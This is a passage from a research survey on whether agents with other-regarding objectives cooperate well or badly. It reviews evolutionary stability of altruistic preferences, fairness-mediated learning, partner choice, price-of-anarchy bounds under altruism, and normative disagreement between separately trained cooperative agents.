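Training can still end in mutual defection. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and agents in the item game also became greedy when they didn't practice against earlier versions of themselves. Trained agents can return to sharing after they retaliate, however. In one recorded game, an agent answered a greedy demand with one of its own and went back to sharing when its co-player did.

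### Contracts that bind only those who sign

Players that have made binding reward transfers to each other don't have to judge each other's intentions or punish each other. But the transfers do nothing about players that refuse to take part.

In a game with three players, each can either gain 1 by defecting or give 1.5 to each of the other two by cooperating. If all defect, each gets 1, and if all cooperate, each gets 3. If players 1 and 2 sign a contract in which each gives the other a little over 40% of its reward, both cooperate and end up with 1.5 each, which is more than they get when all defect. Player 3 gets 4 by not signing and continuing to defect. It would get only 3 by joining, so it prefers to stay out.

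Cooperators could avoid this if they were able to direct their cooperation at each other, as D3C agents do in the continuous prisoner's dilemma. Where they can't, the contract could require all three players to sign before it takes effect. Refusing would then leave player 3 with 1 instead of 4, so signing would be its best choice.

Transfers that agents can opt out of during play are even weaker. In DRIVE, a method by Altmann and colleagues, agents compare rewards and adjust them by the difference. A defector is penalized only after it announces its own reward, so a selfish agent that stays silent keeps its full gain. A designer who controls every agent can make the announcements compulsory, but rival owners would need someone to enforce them.

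## Whether other-regarding agents outperform selfish ones over time

An agent that gives up payoff in one encounter may earn more in the long run if its objective changes what its co-players learn. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a prosocial agent can gain because its co-player no longer risks hunting the stag alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish co-player earns the most by defecting against an agent that always cooperates. Concern for others can raise an agent's own payoff there only if it makes cooperation worthwhile for the co-player too.

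### Acting on one objective, surviving by another

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. Agents act on their preferences, which may include concern for others, but the agents that earn more material payoff become more common. The process can be genetic or cultural, and it can apply to software. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), for instance, treats the deployed copies of an AI agent as a population in which rewards from human users determine which copies multiply.

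DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which caring can pay. Each player chooses a number, and player 1's payoff is

R₁ = a₁(m + κa₂ − a₁)

If κ is positive, a higher number helps the co-player. Take m = 6 and κ = 0.5. A selfish player's best choice is then 3 + a₂/4, so two selfish players both choose 4. A caring agent that adds a third of its co-player's payoff to its own chooses 3 + a₂/3. The table gives the resulting payoffs:

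| Agent, co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 16 | 16 |
| Caring, selfish and aware of it | 16.07 | 16.74 |
| Caring, selfish and unaware of it | 15.89 | 16.67 |
| Caring, caring | 16.88 | 16.88 |

When a selfish co-player knows it faces a caring agent, it expects that agent to choose a higher number and raises its own from 4 to 4.09. This increase is worth slightly more to the caring agent than what it gives up by caring. If the co-player mistakes the agent for a selfish one, it stays at 4, and the caring agent does worse than if it were selfish. Caring therefore benefits the agent in this game only when its co-player can observe its preferences.

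When agents can see each other's preferences, caring agents can spread among selfish ones. The first caring agent earns 16.07 against selfish agents, who earn 16 against each other. Once caring agents are common, a selfish agent earns 16.74 against them, less than the 16.88 they earn against each other. These caring agents add a third of the co-player's payoff to their own, which is the stable weight, κ/(2 − κ). If both players weighted the other's payoff as much as their own, each would earn 18, but that weight isn't stable. If κ is negative, the stable weight is also negative, and two spiteful players earn less than two selfish ones.

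Visible altruism doesn't benefit an agent if its co-player has no reason to respond to it. This is the case in the single-round prisoner's dilemma and its continuous version, where a selfish player's best choice is the same whatever the other player does.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allow agents to have any preferences in *Evolution of Preferences*. They find that if preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient. If it were inefficient, newcomers could act like residents when they meet residents, cooperate with each other, and so earn more than the residents. This is known as the secret handshake argument. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the single-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

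Between these extremes, agents may fake a preference for cooperation. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. In most games, an efficient outcome is then stable only if the gain from defecting is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of the extra ability divided by its chance of success. In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so if deception works half the time, the ability to deceive must cost more than 0.5 to keep deceivers from spreading.

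### A learner that pursues total payoff and fairness

These models assume that agents already play an equilibrium. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) instead simulates how pairs of agents learn. Each agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. At each learning step, an agent tries changing one probability by up to 0.1 and keeps the change if it serves its objective.

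A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), switches between two objectives. With probability

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²)

it keeps a change only if the players' total payoff rises. Otherwise, it keeps the change only if the gap between their payoffs shrinks. Here d is the current gap and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, an FMTL learner always pursues the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, and almost never does when it is 0.3.

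The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the co-player's by b = 2. McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs from random strategies. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs and defecting in nearly all the rest. When one of the two used FMTL, more than 99% of runs ended close to full cooperation.

Fairness changes the selfish learner's incentives. Suppose the FMTL learner cooperates in a share x of rounds and the selfish learner in a share y. Their payoffs are by − cx and bx − cy, so the gap is (b + c)(y − x), which is zero only if both cooperate equally often. If the FMTL learner could always keep the gap at zero, the selfish learner would earn (b − c)y. It would then gain b − c from each extra unit of cooperation, whereas it loses c against a co-player that doesn't respond.

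FMTL approaches this by trial and error. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL learner accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally. This puts the selfish learner ahead, so the FMTL learner prioritises fairness and favours changes that make its cooperation depend on the co-player's. Once the FMTL learner rewards cooperation enough, the selfish learner raises its own payoff by cooperating more.

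McAvoy and colleagues also tested the parts separately. A learner that pursued only the total payoff usually cooperated unconditionally, and its selfish co-player exploited it. One that pursued only fairness often settled for equal but low payoffs. One that combined fairness with selfishness did about as badly as two selfish learners playing each other.

They then repeated the comparison in other games. The table shows how often runs ended close to the highest total payoff, and how often they ended with nearly equal payoffs:

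| Game | Highest total: both selfish | Highest total: one FMTL | Equal: both selfish | Equal: one FMTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, standard | 6% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% | >99% | >99% |
| Stag Hunt, two versions | 63%, 38% | 90%, 60% | >99% | >99% |
| Chicken, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | 27% | >99% |
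| Chicken, taking turns is best | >99% | >99% | 22% | >99% |

FMTL did worst in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player cooperating alone lowers the total payoff. In that game, an FMTL learner that has reached mutual defection can't escape it, because the first step towards cooperation serves neither of its objectives. FMTL only makes the pair less likely to reach mutual defection in the first place.

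### When selfish learning dies out

In the games that McAvoy and colleagues studied, an FMTL learner never earned more than its selfish co-player. It can still spread, because selection depends on how its earnings compare with those of the whole population. In the standard dilemma, an FMTL learner eventually earns close to 1 per round with a selfish co-player, while selfish learners average roughly 0.06 with each other. An FMTL learner also earns more than a selfish learner does when each is paired with an FMTL learner, so selfish learners decline whatever their share of the population.

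This advantage takes time to appear. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning dominates, because FMTL makes sacrifices before its co-player has responded. After about 60 steps, FMTL dominates, and it displaces selfish learners even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first. With enough time, FMTL also took over in every version of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in the versions of Chicken where mutual cooperation is best.

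In the version of Chicken where taking turns is best, selfish pairs already reach nearly the highest possible total payoff, so FMTL has no clear advantage. FMTL divides the payoff much more fairly, but selection acts on average payoffs, which a fairer division doesn't raise.

These results show that selfish learning is vulnerable to one particular rival, but not that FMTL would survive rivals designed to exploit it. McAvoy and colleagues also chose σ separately for most games to maximise FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results. To follow the rule, an agent must judge how a change would affect both players' payoffs. The rule treats equal payoffs as fair, so it needs a different standard of fairness when one player gains more from cooperation than the other. The main tests involved only pairs, where withholding cooperation affects only the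 defector.

Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, reached a similar conclusion about unconditional concern using a different model, in which evolution sets how rewarding a reinforcement learner finds each outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Learners that found their own cooperation rewarding, whatever the co-player did, fared worse than every rival they met in pairwise contests. Learners that valued mutual cooperation but disliked being exploited tended to be stable, although rewards that always led to defection also succeeded in the simulations.

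### People facing an unfair opponent

To see whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The students didn't know that their opponent was a computer program. Mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents and mutual defection paid each side 10 cents. If only one side defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator got nothing.

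Some students faced an "extortionate" program, which cooperated just often enough that students earned more by cooperating, though most of the gain went to the program. A student who always cooperated would average about 19 cents a round and the program about 37, compared with 10 each if the student always defected. Others faced a "generous" program, where both sides would earn 30 cents a round if the student always cooperated. In both cases, each cent that a student's cooperation added to the program's payoff also earned the student a third of a cent.

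A selfish learner should therefore learn to cooperate with either program. The students began by cooperating 31.3% of the time with both. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. With milder versions of the programs, the gap over the whole game was smaller (65% and 40%) and not statistically significant. It disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

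The students evidently cared about more than money, but the experiment doesn't isolate fairness. The generous program opened by cooperating and cooperated more often, so students who simply returned cooperation would have behaved much the same way.

### When a fixed action is enough

A caring agent has to work out how to respond to each co-player, and doing so may reduce its payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare such agents with simpler ones that always choose the same action. In the number game above, the best fixed choice against a caring agent is 4.5. An agent that makes this choice earns 16.88, exactly what a caring agent earns against another caring agent. If working out a response reduces the payoff at all, the fixed-action agent earns more against a caring agent than another caring agent would.

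A population that always chooses 4.5 isn't stable either, because an agent that always chooses 4.125 earns 17.02 against it. Agents that choose lower numbers keep displacing the rest until everyone chooses 4, the selfish equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a class of single games that includes this one, always playing the selfish equilibrium is the only stable strategy, however small the penalty for working out responses. The secret handshake can't displace it, because adapting to each co-player carries a larger penalty than repeating one action.

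Caring agents can gain an advantage over fixed-action agents when they play several games. A caring agent applies the same weight to its co-player's payoff in every game, while a fixed-action agent needs a separate action for each game or must use one that fits some of them badly. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two versions of the number game and penalized agents for each distinct action they stored. When the penalty was high enough, the populations settled on agents with a single, usually nonzero, weight on the co-player's payoff. Fixed-action agents still won if the two versions were nearly identical or if one of them almost never came up.

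The sign of the weight that evolved depended on how often κ was negative. When κ was 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, the agents became altruistic. When it was −0.5 in nine games out of ten, they became spiteful, and their total payoff fell almost to the lowest level in the simulations.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed penalties. In most of the simulations, the penalty for storing an action was 100 or 200 times the penalty for being able to work out responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty at about the lowest level that reliably made agents with a single weight win. They argue that an agent develops a general way of making decisions once but has to learn and recognise each new situation separately. This is plausible, but the model assumes both penalties without measuring them, and it also assumes that agents know each other's preferences.

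### Being chosen as a partner

So far, agents have had to play with whoever they met. If they can leave a partner, a cooperator may recover its losses. Suppose a cooperator in the running prisoner's dilemma loses its first round to a defector, then finds another cooperator and stays with it. After n rounds it has earned 3(n − 1). The defector gets 4 in the first round but then finds only other defectors and gets 1 per round, so it has earned 4 + (n − 1). The two are level after three rounds, and the cooperator is ahead from the fourth.

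This requires partners to recognise and prefer cooperative agents. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether people do so in Coins. They trained agents with social value orientation targets of 0° (selfish) or 45° (equal rewards). The selfish agents took every coin they could, while the prosocial ones learned to leave their co-player's coins alone. Each kind also came in a clumsy version that made half its moves at random.

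In the first two studies, 200 participants each played one-minute games with all four agents, rated them and compared them in pairs. They judged the prosocial agents much warmer and preferred them to the selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one. Clumsiness makes a selfish agent less harmful, but this can't fully explain that preference, because perceived competence still affected preferences after McKee and colleagues accounted for participants' scores.

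In the third study, 301 people each played one game with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. Each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, and perceived competence had no clear effect. Ratings of warmth and competence explained about 24% of the variation in people's choices, while the scores explained 10%.

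A prosocial objective can therefore make people more willing to play with an agent again. The studies didn't test whether the agent benefits from this, and it might not, because a person may return to a prosocial agent to exploit it. Some participants took coins from the prosocial agents, though several described feeling guilty about it.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) analyses which preferences survive when agents can choose partners freely. Selfish agents may get stuck in inefficient play. Agents that care only about the total payoff may accept an unfair share of it. An agent that adds any fixed fraction of its co-player's payoff to its own also loses to some rival in at least one game.

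Two kinds of preference avoid these problems when agents can see each other's preferences. Agents with the first kind seek efficient play first and their own payoff second. Agents with the second kind care only about interactions with each other, and maximise the total payoff in those interactions. If preferences are hidden, only the second kind keeps its advantage. Wang and Wu call it parochial because it gives no weight to outsiders' payoffs.

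### Where caring pays and where selection removes it

Other-regarding agents are most likely to do well over time where co-players can recognise that they care and have both a reason and enough time to respond. Their caring must also be hard to fake, and they must be able to stop cooperating with defectors. Selection works against them where encounters are brief or anonymous, or where they cooperate unconditionally. Population size and the way agents meet can change these results.

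Population size matters because a caring agent may help its co-player more than itself. In the number game, the first caring agent earns 16.07 and its selfish co-player earns 16.74. If those two are the whole population, selection favours the selfish one. If every agent plays every other, a single caring agent with this weight earns more than the selfish average only when the population has at least 13 members. Owners who judge their agents against rivals' agents therefore have less reason to make them caring than owners who look only at their own agents' returns.

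The other exception arises when similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) concludes that evolution favours purely selfish preferences only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Suppose instead that cooperating raises an agent's chance of meeting a cooperator by σ. (This σ is unrelated to FMTL's tolerance for inequality.) In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 3σ on average, so cooperators earn more than defectors when σ is above 1/3.

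Alger and Weibull (2013) show in *Homo Moralis* that the preference that evolves under these conditions combines the agent's own payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. The stable weight on the second part equals σ. In the running game, an agent with this preference cooperates when σ is above 1/3, even if no one can observe its preference. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds a similar idea into training by giving agents artificial genes and weighting each co-player's reward by genetic similarity. If two agents share three of four genes, each adds three quarters of the other's reward to its own. In the running game, cooperating with such a co-player would raise an agent's objective by 1.25, while cooperating with one that shares none of its genes would lower it by 1.

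## Games in which agents who care reach worse or incompatible outcomes

Other-regarding agents can also do badly when none of their co-players is selfish. The simplest cause is too much concern.

### Sacrifices that help too little

Suppose two agents can each give up 3 units of payoff to raise the other's by 1. By the threshold c/(b + c), an agent helps if α is above 3/4. Two agents with α = 0.8 therefore both help, and each ends up with −2. Two agents with α = 0.5 don't help, so they stay at 0, as selfish agents would.

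Mutual help is a bad outcome even by the agents' own objectives. With α = 0.8, an agent's objective in each situation is:

| | Co-player doesn't help | Co-player helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent doesn't help** | 0 | −2.2 |
| **Agent helps** | 0.2 | −2 |

Helping always adds 0.2 to each agent's objective, but the co-player's help subtracts 2.2 from it. So the agents are in a new prisoner's dilemma, in which helping is equivalent to defecting.

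Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, study Berge equilibrium, an extreme form of concern in which each player's co-players act to maximise that player's payoff. With two players, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium between agents with α = 1. It leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but to a payoff of −2 for each player in the helping game.

Such players are also hard to organise. Savva and colleagues consider a planner who doesn't know what the participants want and must design a procedure whose equilibria always match some rule for making collective choices. The participants may rank the options in any order, and the rule must never select an option when everyone prefers another. The paper proves that the only rule that works under these conditions is dictatorship, where one participant's favourite always wins. Among self-interested participants,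 the same problem arises with two people but disappears with three or more. The theorem is an argument against complete selflessness, but it doesn't cover players with moderate concern for others.

In a more practical example, two drivers can use a shared road, which takes each driver 1 minute for every car on it, or their own private detours, which take 60 minutes. If both use the shared road, each needs 2 minutes, for a total of 4. A selfless driver would take the detour to save the other driver a minute. In the best equilibrium for two selfless drivers, one takes the detour and the total is 61 minutes. In the worst, both take their detours, because neither can shorten the other's trip by returning to the shared road.

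The price of stability is the total loss at the best Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. In this example it is about 15, and lengthening the detour raises it without limit. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) finds that it is unbounded for selfless players in traffic games where delay rises linearly, but exactly 1 at α = 0.5. The two drivers would leave the shared road only with a weight above 58/59, so this failure requires almost complete selflessness.

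### When everyone shares the objective

With two players, keeping α at or below 0.5 rules out sacrifices that cost more than they give. It doesn't rule out bad equilibria, as this coordination game shows:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players always get the same payoff, so every α produces the same objective. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since a player that switches alone lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0. If player 2 chooses A with probability y, player 1's gradient raises its own probability of choosing A only when y is above 1/3. Two gradient learners that start with random probabilities of choosing A both end up choosing B whenever those probabilities add up to less than 2/3, which happens in 2/9 of cases.

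Chen and colleagues point out that such equilibria are local optima. So was the outcome that D3C couldn't help players escape when they already weighted both losses equally.

Something similar may have happened in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), which trained seven agents in Clean Up to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The group's harvest levelled off at about 40 apples per episode. Two agents harvested, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. When the agents instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of their expected returns, the group harvested about 120 apples and divided them fairly evenly. A logarithm rises more slowly as returns grow, so this objective values an extra apple more when it goes to an agent that has few.

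This doesn't show that a summed reward generally fails in Clean Up. In the same software, Guo and colleagues got a far higher return with a common reward than with selfish training. Xu and colleagues also trained their agents for only 300,000 time steps, so the agents may have needed more time. But with logarithms too, the group that counted all agents equally harvested the least. The best group counted each co-player's logarithm at 0.7 times its own.

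### How altruism changes the worst equilibrium

Chen and colleagues ask how inefficient an equilibrium can be when the players are partly altruistic. They measure altruism with τ instead of α. A player with altruism level τ gives each co-player's cost τ times the weight it gives its own, so with two players τ = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1/3, and τ = 1 to α = 1/2.

Their proofs adapt the smoothness argument behind D3C, which bounds the price of anarchy by λ/(1 − μ), by changing the equilibrium condition. At an equilibrium, a selfish player can't lower its own cost by switching alone to its part of the best outcome. An altruist may be able to, but its saving is at most τ times the increase in everyone else's cost. The proofs then add up these conditions over all players and find values of λ and μ that fit every game in the class.

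The altruist's condition shows how altruism can do harm. If a player would hurt the others by being the only one to leave a bad outcome, an altruist has a reason to stay that a selfish player lacks.

Bounds proved this way also apply to learners that never settle on an equilibrium. They limit the average total cost over many rounds, as long as each learner eventually does at least as well, by its own objective, as it would have by always playing its best single action.

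The table shows the bounds for four classes of games in which all players are equally altruistic. Caragiannis and colleagues had earlier derived the two congestion formulas for pure equilibria, in which players don't randomise.

| Class of game | Price of anarchy | τ = 0 | τ = 1/2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4τ)/(2 + τ) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, n players | n/(1 − τ) | n | 2n | unbounded |
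| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion (pure equilibria) | 4/(3 + τ) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a cost-sharing game, players choose facilities and split the cost of each one equally among its users. Suppose ten players all use a facility that costs 20, although one that costs 1 would serve them equally well. Each pays 2. A player that moves alone to the cheaper one saves 1, but the other nine must then cover the full 20, so together they pay 2 more. At τ = 1/2, the player counts half of that increase, which cancels its saving, so it has no reason to move. Selfish players would leave any facility that cost more than 10. At τ = 1, players would stay however much the facility cost, because a single departure always adds 1 to the total. If all ten moved together, the total would fall from 20 to 1.

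In a linear congestion game, players choose sets of roads or machines, and the delay on each rises linearly with the number of users. Chen and colleagues give an example with three drivers. Each of three main roads takes 2 minutes per car on it, and each of three side roads takes 1 minute per car. Each driver has a short route, which uses one main road and one side road, and a long route, which uses the other two main roads and a different side road. If all three drivers take their short routes, no two share a road and each needs 3 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two cars and each driver needs 9 minutes.

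A driver that switches alone from the long route to the short one saves 1 minute but delays the others by a total of 1 minute. Drivers who minimise total travel time therefore have no reason to switch, so they can remain at 9 minutes. For selfish drivers, the short route is dominant, so they reach the best outcome. This makes the example stronger than the bounds alone suggest, because here a fully shared objective introduces a bad equilibrium where selfishness causes no problem at all. (The drivers are indifferent at 9 minutes, so a learner might leave by chance. Making the main roads slightly faster gives them a positive reason to stay.)

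Valid utility games include problems such as choosing where to build facilities, where each additional facility adds less to total welfare. Altruism leaves the bound for these games at 2, even if some players are more altruistic than others. For example, suppose player 1 can serve town A or town B and earns 1 either way. Player 2 can serve town A or stay out, and earns 1 only if it serves A while player 1 serves B. If player 1 serves A and player 2 stays out, neither can change anyone's payoff by moving alone, so caring about the other gives neither a reason to move. Their total payoff is 1, half of the 2 they would earn if player 1 served B and player 2 served A.

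Altruism lowers the bound in symmetric singleton congestion games, where every player chooses one road from the same set. Suppose two drivers each give weight τ to the other's travel time. Both are on a road that takes 1 minute per car, and the alternative always takes 2 + τ minutes. A driver who leaves adds τ to their own time and saves the other driver 1 minute, which they also value at τ, so they have no incentive to switch. The total is 4 minutes, compared with 3 + τ if one driver left, and the ratio of the two is the bound, 4/(3 + τ). Altruism helps here because leaving a crowded road saves time for the drivers who remain, so drivers who care about the others are more willing to make the switch that reduces total time.

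This advantage disappears if players randomise. When m players each choose one of m identical machines at random, the expected total cost is 2m − 1, compared with m when each has its own machine. Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost can approach 2 as m grows.

### Why the worst case and the typical case can move apart

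More outcomes are stable when players are altruistic, and these can include good ones that selfish players would abandon. Chen and colleagues show that when all players have the same altruism level τ, the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2/(1 + τ). This bound falls from 2 to 1 as τ rises from 0 to 1, while the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to 3. In a cost-sharing game with ten players, the bound on the price of stability falls from 2.9 to 1, but the price of anarchy becomes unbounded.

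Neither measure predicts which outcome learners will reach. The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, and which game is worst can change with the level of altruism. Typical outcomes can therefore improve even as the bound gets worse. Training agents on a fully shared objective makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but the agents may still not reach it.

*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) finds that when buyers value a good differently, inefficient equilibria that exclude buyers with low valuations can survive even among strongly altruistic traders.

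### Altruists among selfish players

When players have different levels of altruism, the guarantees become weaker. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of

(5 + 2τ_max + 2τ_min)/(2 − τ_max + 2τ_min)

where τ_max and τ_min are the highest and lowest levels in the group. If some players are selfish and others have τ = 1, the bound is 7, more than twice its value when everyone has τ = 1. This is only an upper limit, and the true worst case may be much better. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* also studies unequal levels and reports no examples that come close to its bounds.

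There is firmer evidence of harm in models with many small drivers. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, compares mixed traffic with traffic in which everyone is selfish. His example has three roads, which we can put in minutes:

- Road 1 always takes 20 minutes.
- Road 2 has a delay proportional to its traffic, and takes 10 minutes when half of all drivers use it.
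- Road 3 always takes 10 minutes, but only half of the drivers have access to it.

If everyone is selfish, the drivers without access to road 3 use road 2 and the rest use road 3, so everyone needs 10 minutes. If the drivers without access become altruists who count the delay they cause to others, each of them counts road 2 as 20 minutes, 10 for their own time and 10 for the delay to others, so they are willing to take road 1. The selfish drivers can then move to road 2, which still takes 10 minutes. The average rises from 10 minutes to 15 because the altruists have made room for drivers who already had an equally fast road.

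Brown proves that this increase of 50% is the largest possible with linear delays on series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. It is larger than the worst loss from selfishness in such games, where the price of anarchy is 4/3. The potential harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%. It also grows when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If delay can rise with the fourth power of traffic, mixed traffic can take three times as long as selfish traffic.

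The example depends on unequal access. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that on series-parallel networks, adding altruists never increases total travel time if all drivers can use every route. A similar result holds for symmetric singleton games. If a fraction f of the players minimise the total cost and the rest are selfish, Chen and colleagues bound the price of anarchy for pure equilibria at (4 − 2f)/(3 − f), which falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 with all. A fleet of altruistic vehicles is therefore less likely to increase total travel time if it can use the same routes as other traffic than if its routes are restricted.

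### Two kinds of fairness

Even agents that could all reach a good outcome may disagree about which one to choose. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study bargaining problems, in which several equilibria are efficient but the players rank them differently. Their main example is an uneven version of a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

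| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the group. Bach maximises total welfare, with a sum of 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky maximises the lower payoff. The Nash welfare function multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It ranks choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both can see above either concert, because the expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

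Weighting the co-player's payoff doesn't reliably lead both agents to choose the same concert. At α = 0.5, both prefer Bach, but both going to Stravinsky is still an equilibrium. At α = 1, player 1 prefers Stravinsky for player 2's sake, and player 2 prefers Bach for player 1's sake. If each acts on that preference, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

An early draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, reports what happened when agents played this game repeatedly. The draft tests two methods that usually produce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One is the opponent shaping of Foerster and colleagues. The other is amTFT, a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a separate policy for punishing defection. Some amTFT agents maximised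 total welfare, and others maximised total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. The table gives average payoffs per round, based on 40 training runs:

| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent shaping, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Opponent shaping, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both amTFT with total welfare, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both amTFT with inequality penalty, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
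| One amTFT agent of each kind | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents that used opponent shaping lost about half their payoffs when they met partners from other training runs. Different runs had settled on Bach, Stravinsky or alternation between them. An agent that had learned to retaliate against departures from one pattern would retaliate against a partner that followed another. The same method led separately trained agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome.

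The amTFT agents with different welfare functions did even worse. One always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky. Neither responded to the mismatch, because amTFT punishes a co-player that gains by defecting, and neither agent was gaining.

Each of these agents was trying to reach an outcome that is good for the group by a reasonable standard, so none had selfish co-players to guard against. Two companies could create the same problem by training one agent with a prosocial reward and the other with inequity aversion, even if each agent worked well with copies of itself.

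### Agents with more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which accept several welfare functions. When such an agent sees that its co-player is following a different welfare function that it also accepts, it picks again at random from those it accepts. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them.

They tested this in a version of Coins where two coins appear at once. Both players must step on one of them, the cooperation coin, together to collect it, and one player benefits from it more. Only one player can collect the other coin. Total welfare is highest if the players always take the cooperation coin, but the payoffs are more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes the other coin.

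A score of 1 in their tests means that the players did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 if both agents maximised total welfare and 0.95 if both penalised inequality. Pairs with one agent of each kind scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which welfare function. The low score probably came from pairs in which the advantaged player cared only about total welfare, so it treated the other's attempts to reduce inequality as defection and punished them. In the reverse pairing, each player is willing to make a concession that the other doesn't demand.

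Making one agent in the failing pair norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed. Two norm-adaptive agents also scored 0.91.

Flexibility has a price, however, because a stubborn co-player can exploit it. In the concert game, suppose both agents announce the standards they accept, and then follow one chosen at random from those they have in common. Stastny and colleagues measured these payoffs:

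| | Player 2 accepts only total welfare | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only total welfare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both are flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on total welfare, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing, so the choice of standards is now a game of Chicken.

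Stastny and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose two agents following total welfare are in equilibrium, and so are two agents following equality. When player 1 follows total welfare and player 2 follows equality, player 1 can't get more than 2, the payoff it would get by following equality too. If it could, it would gain by switching from equality to total welfare, so the pair following equality would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't get more than 1. Agents that do better than this when their standards differ must be exploitable in some other match.

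The owners could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function before training. This is realistic for a simple game, but less so when the agents are complex and their owners are rivals. The experiments also assume that each agent knows its co-player's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it difficult to tell a different idea of fairness from ordinary defection.

### Whose units count

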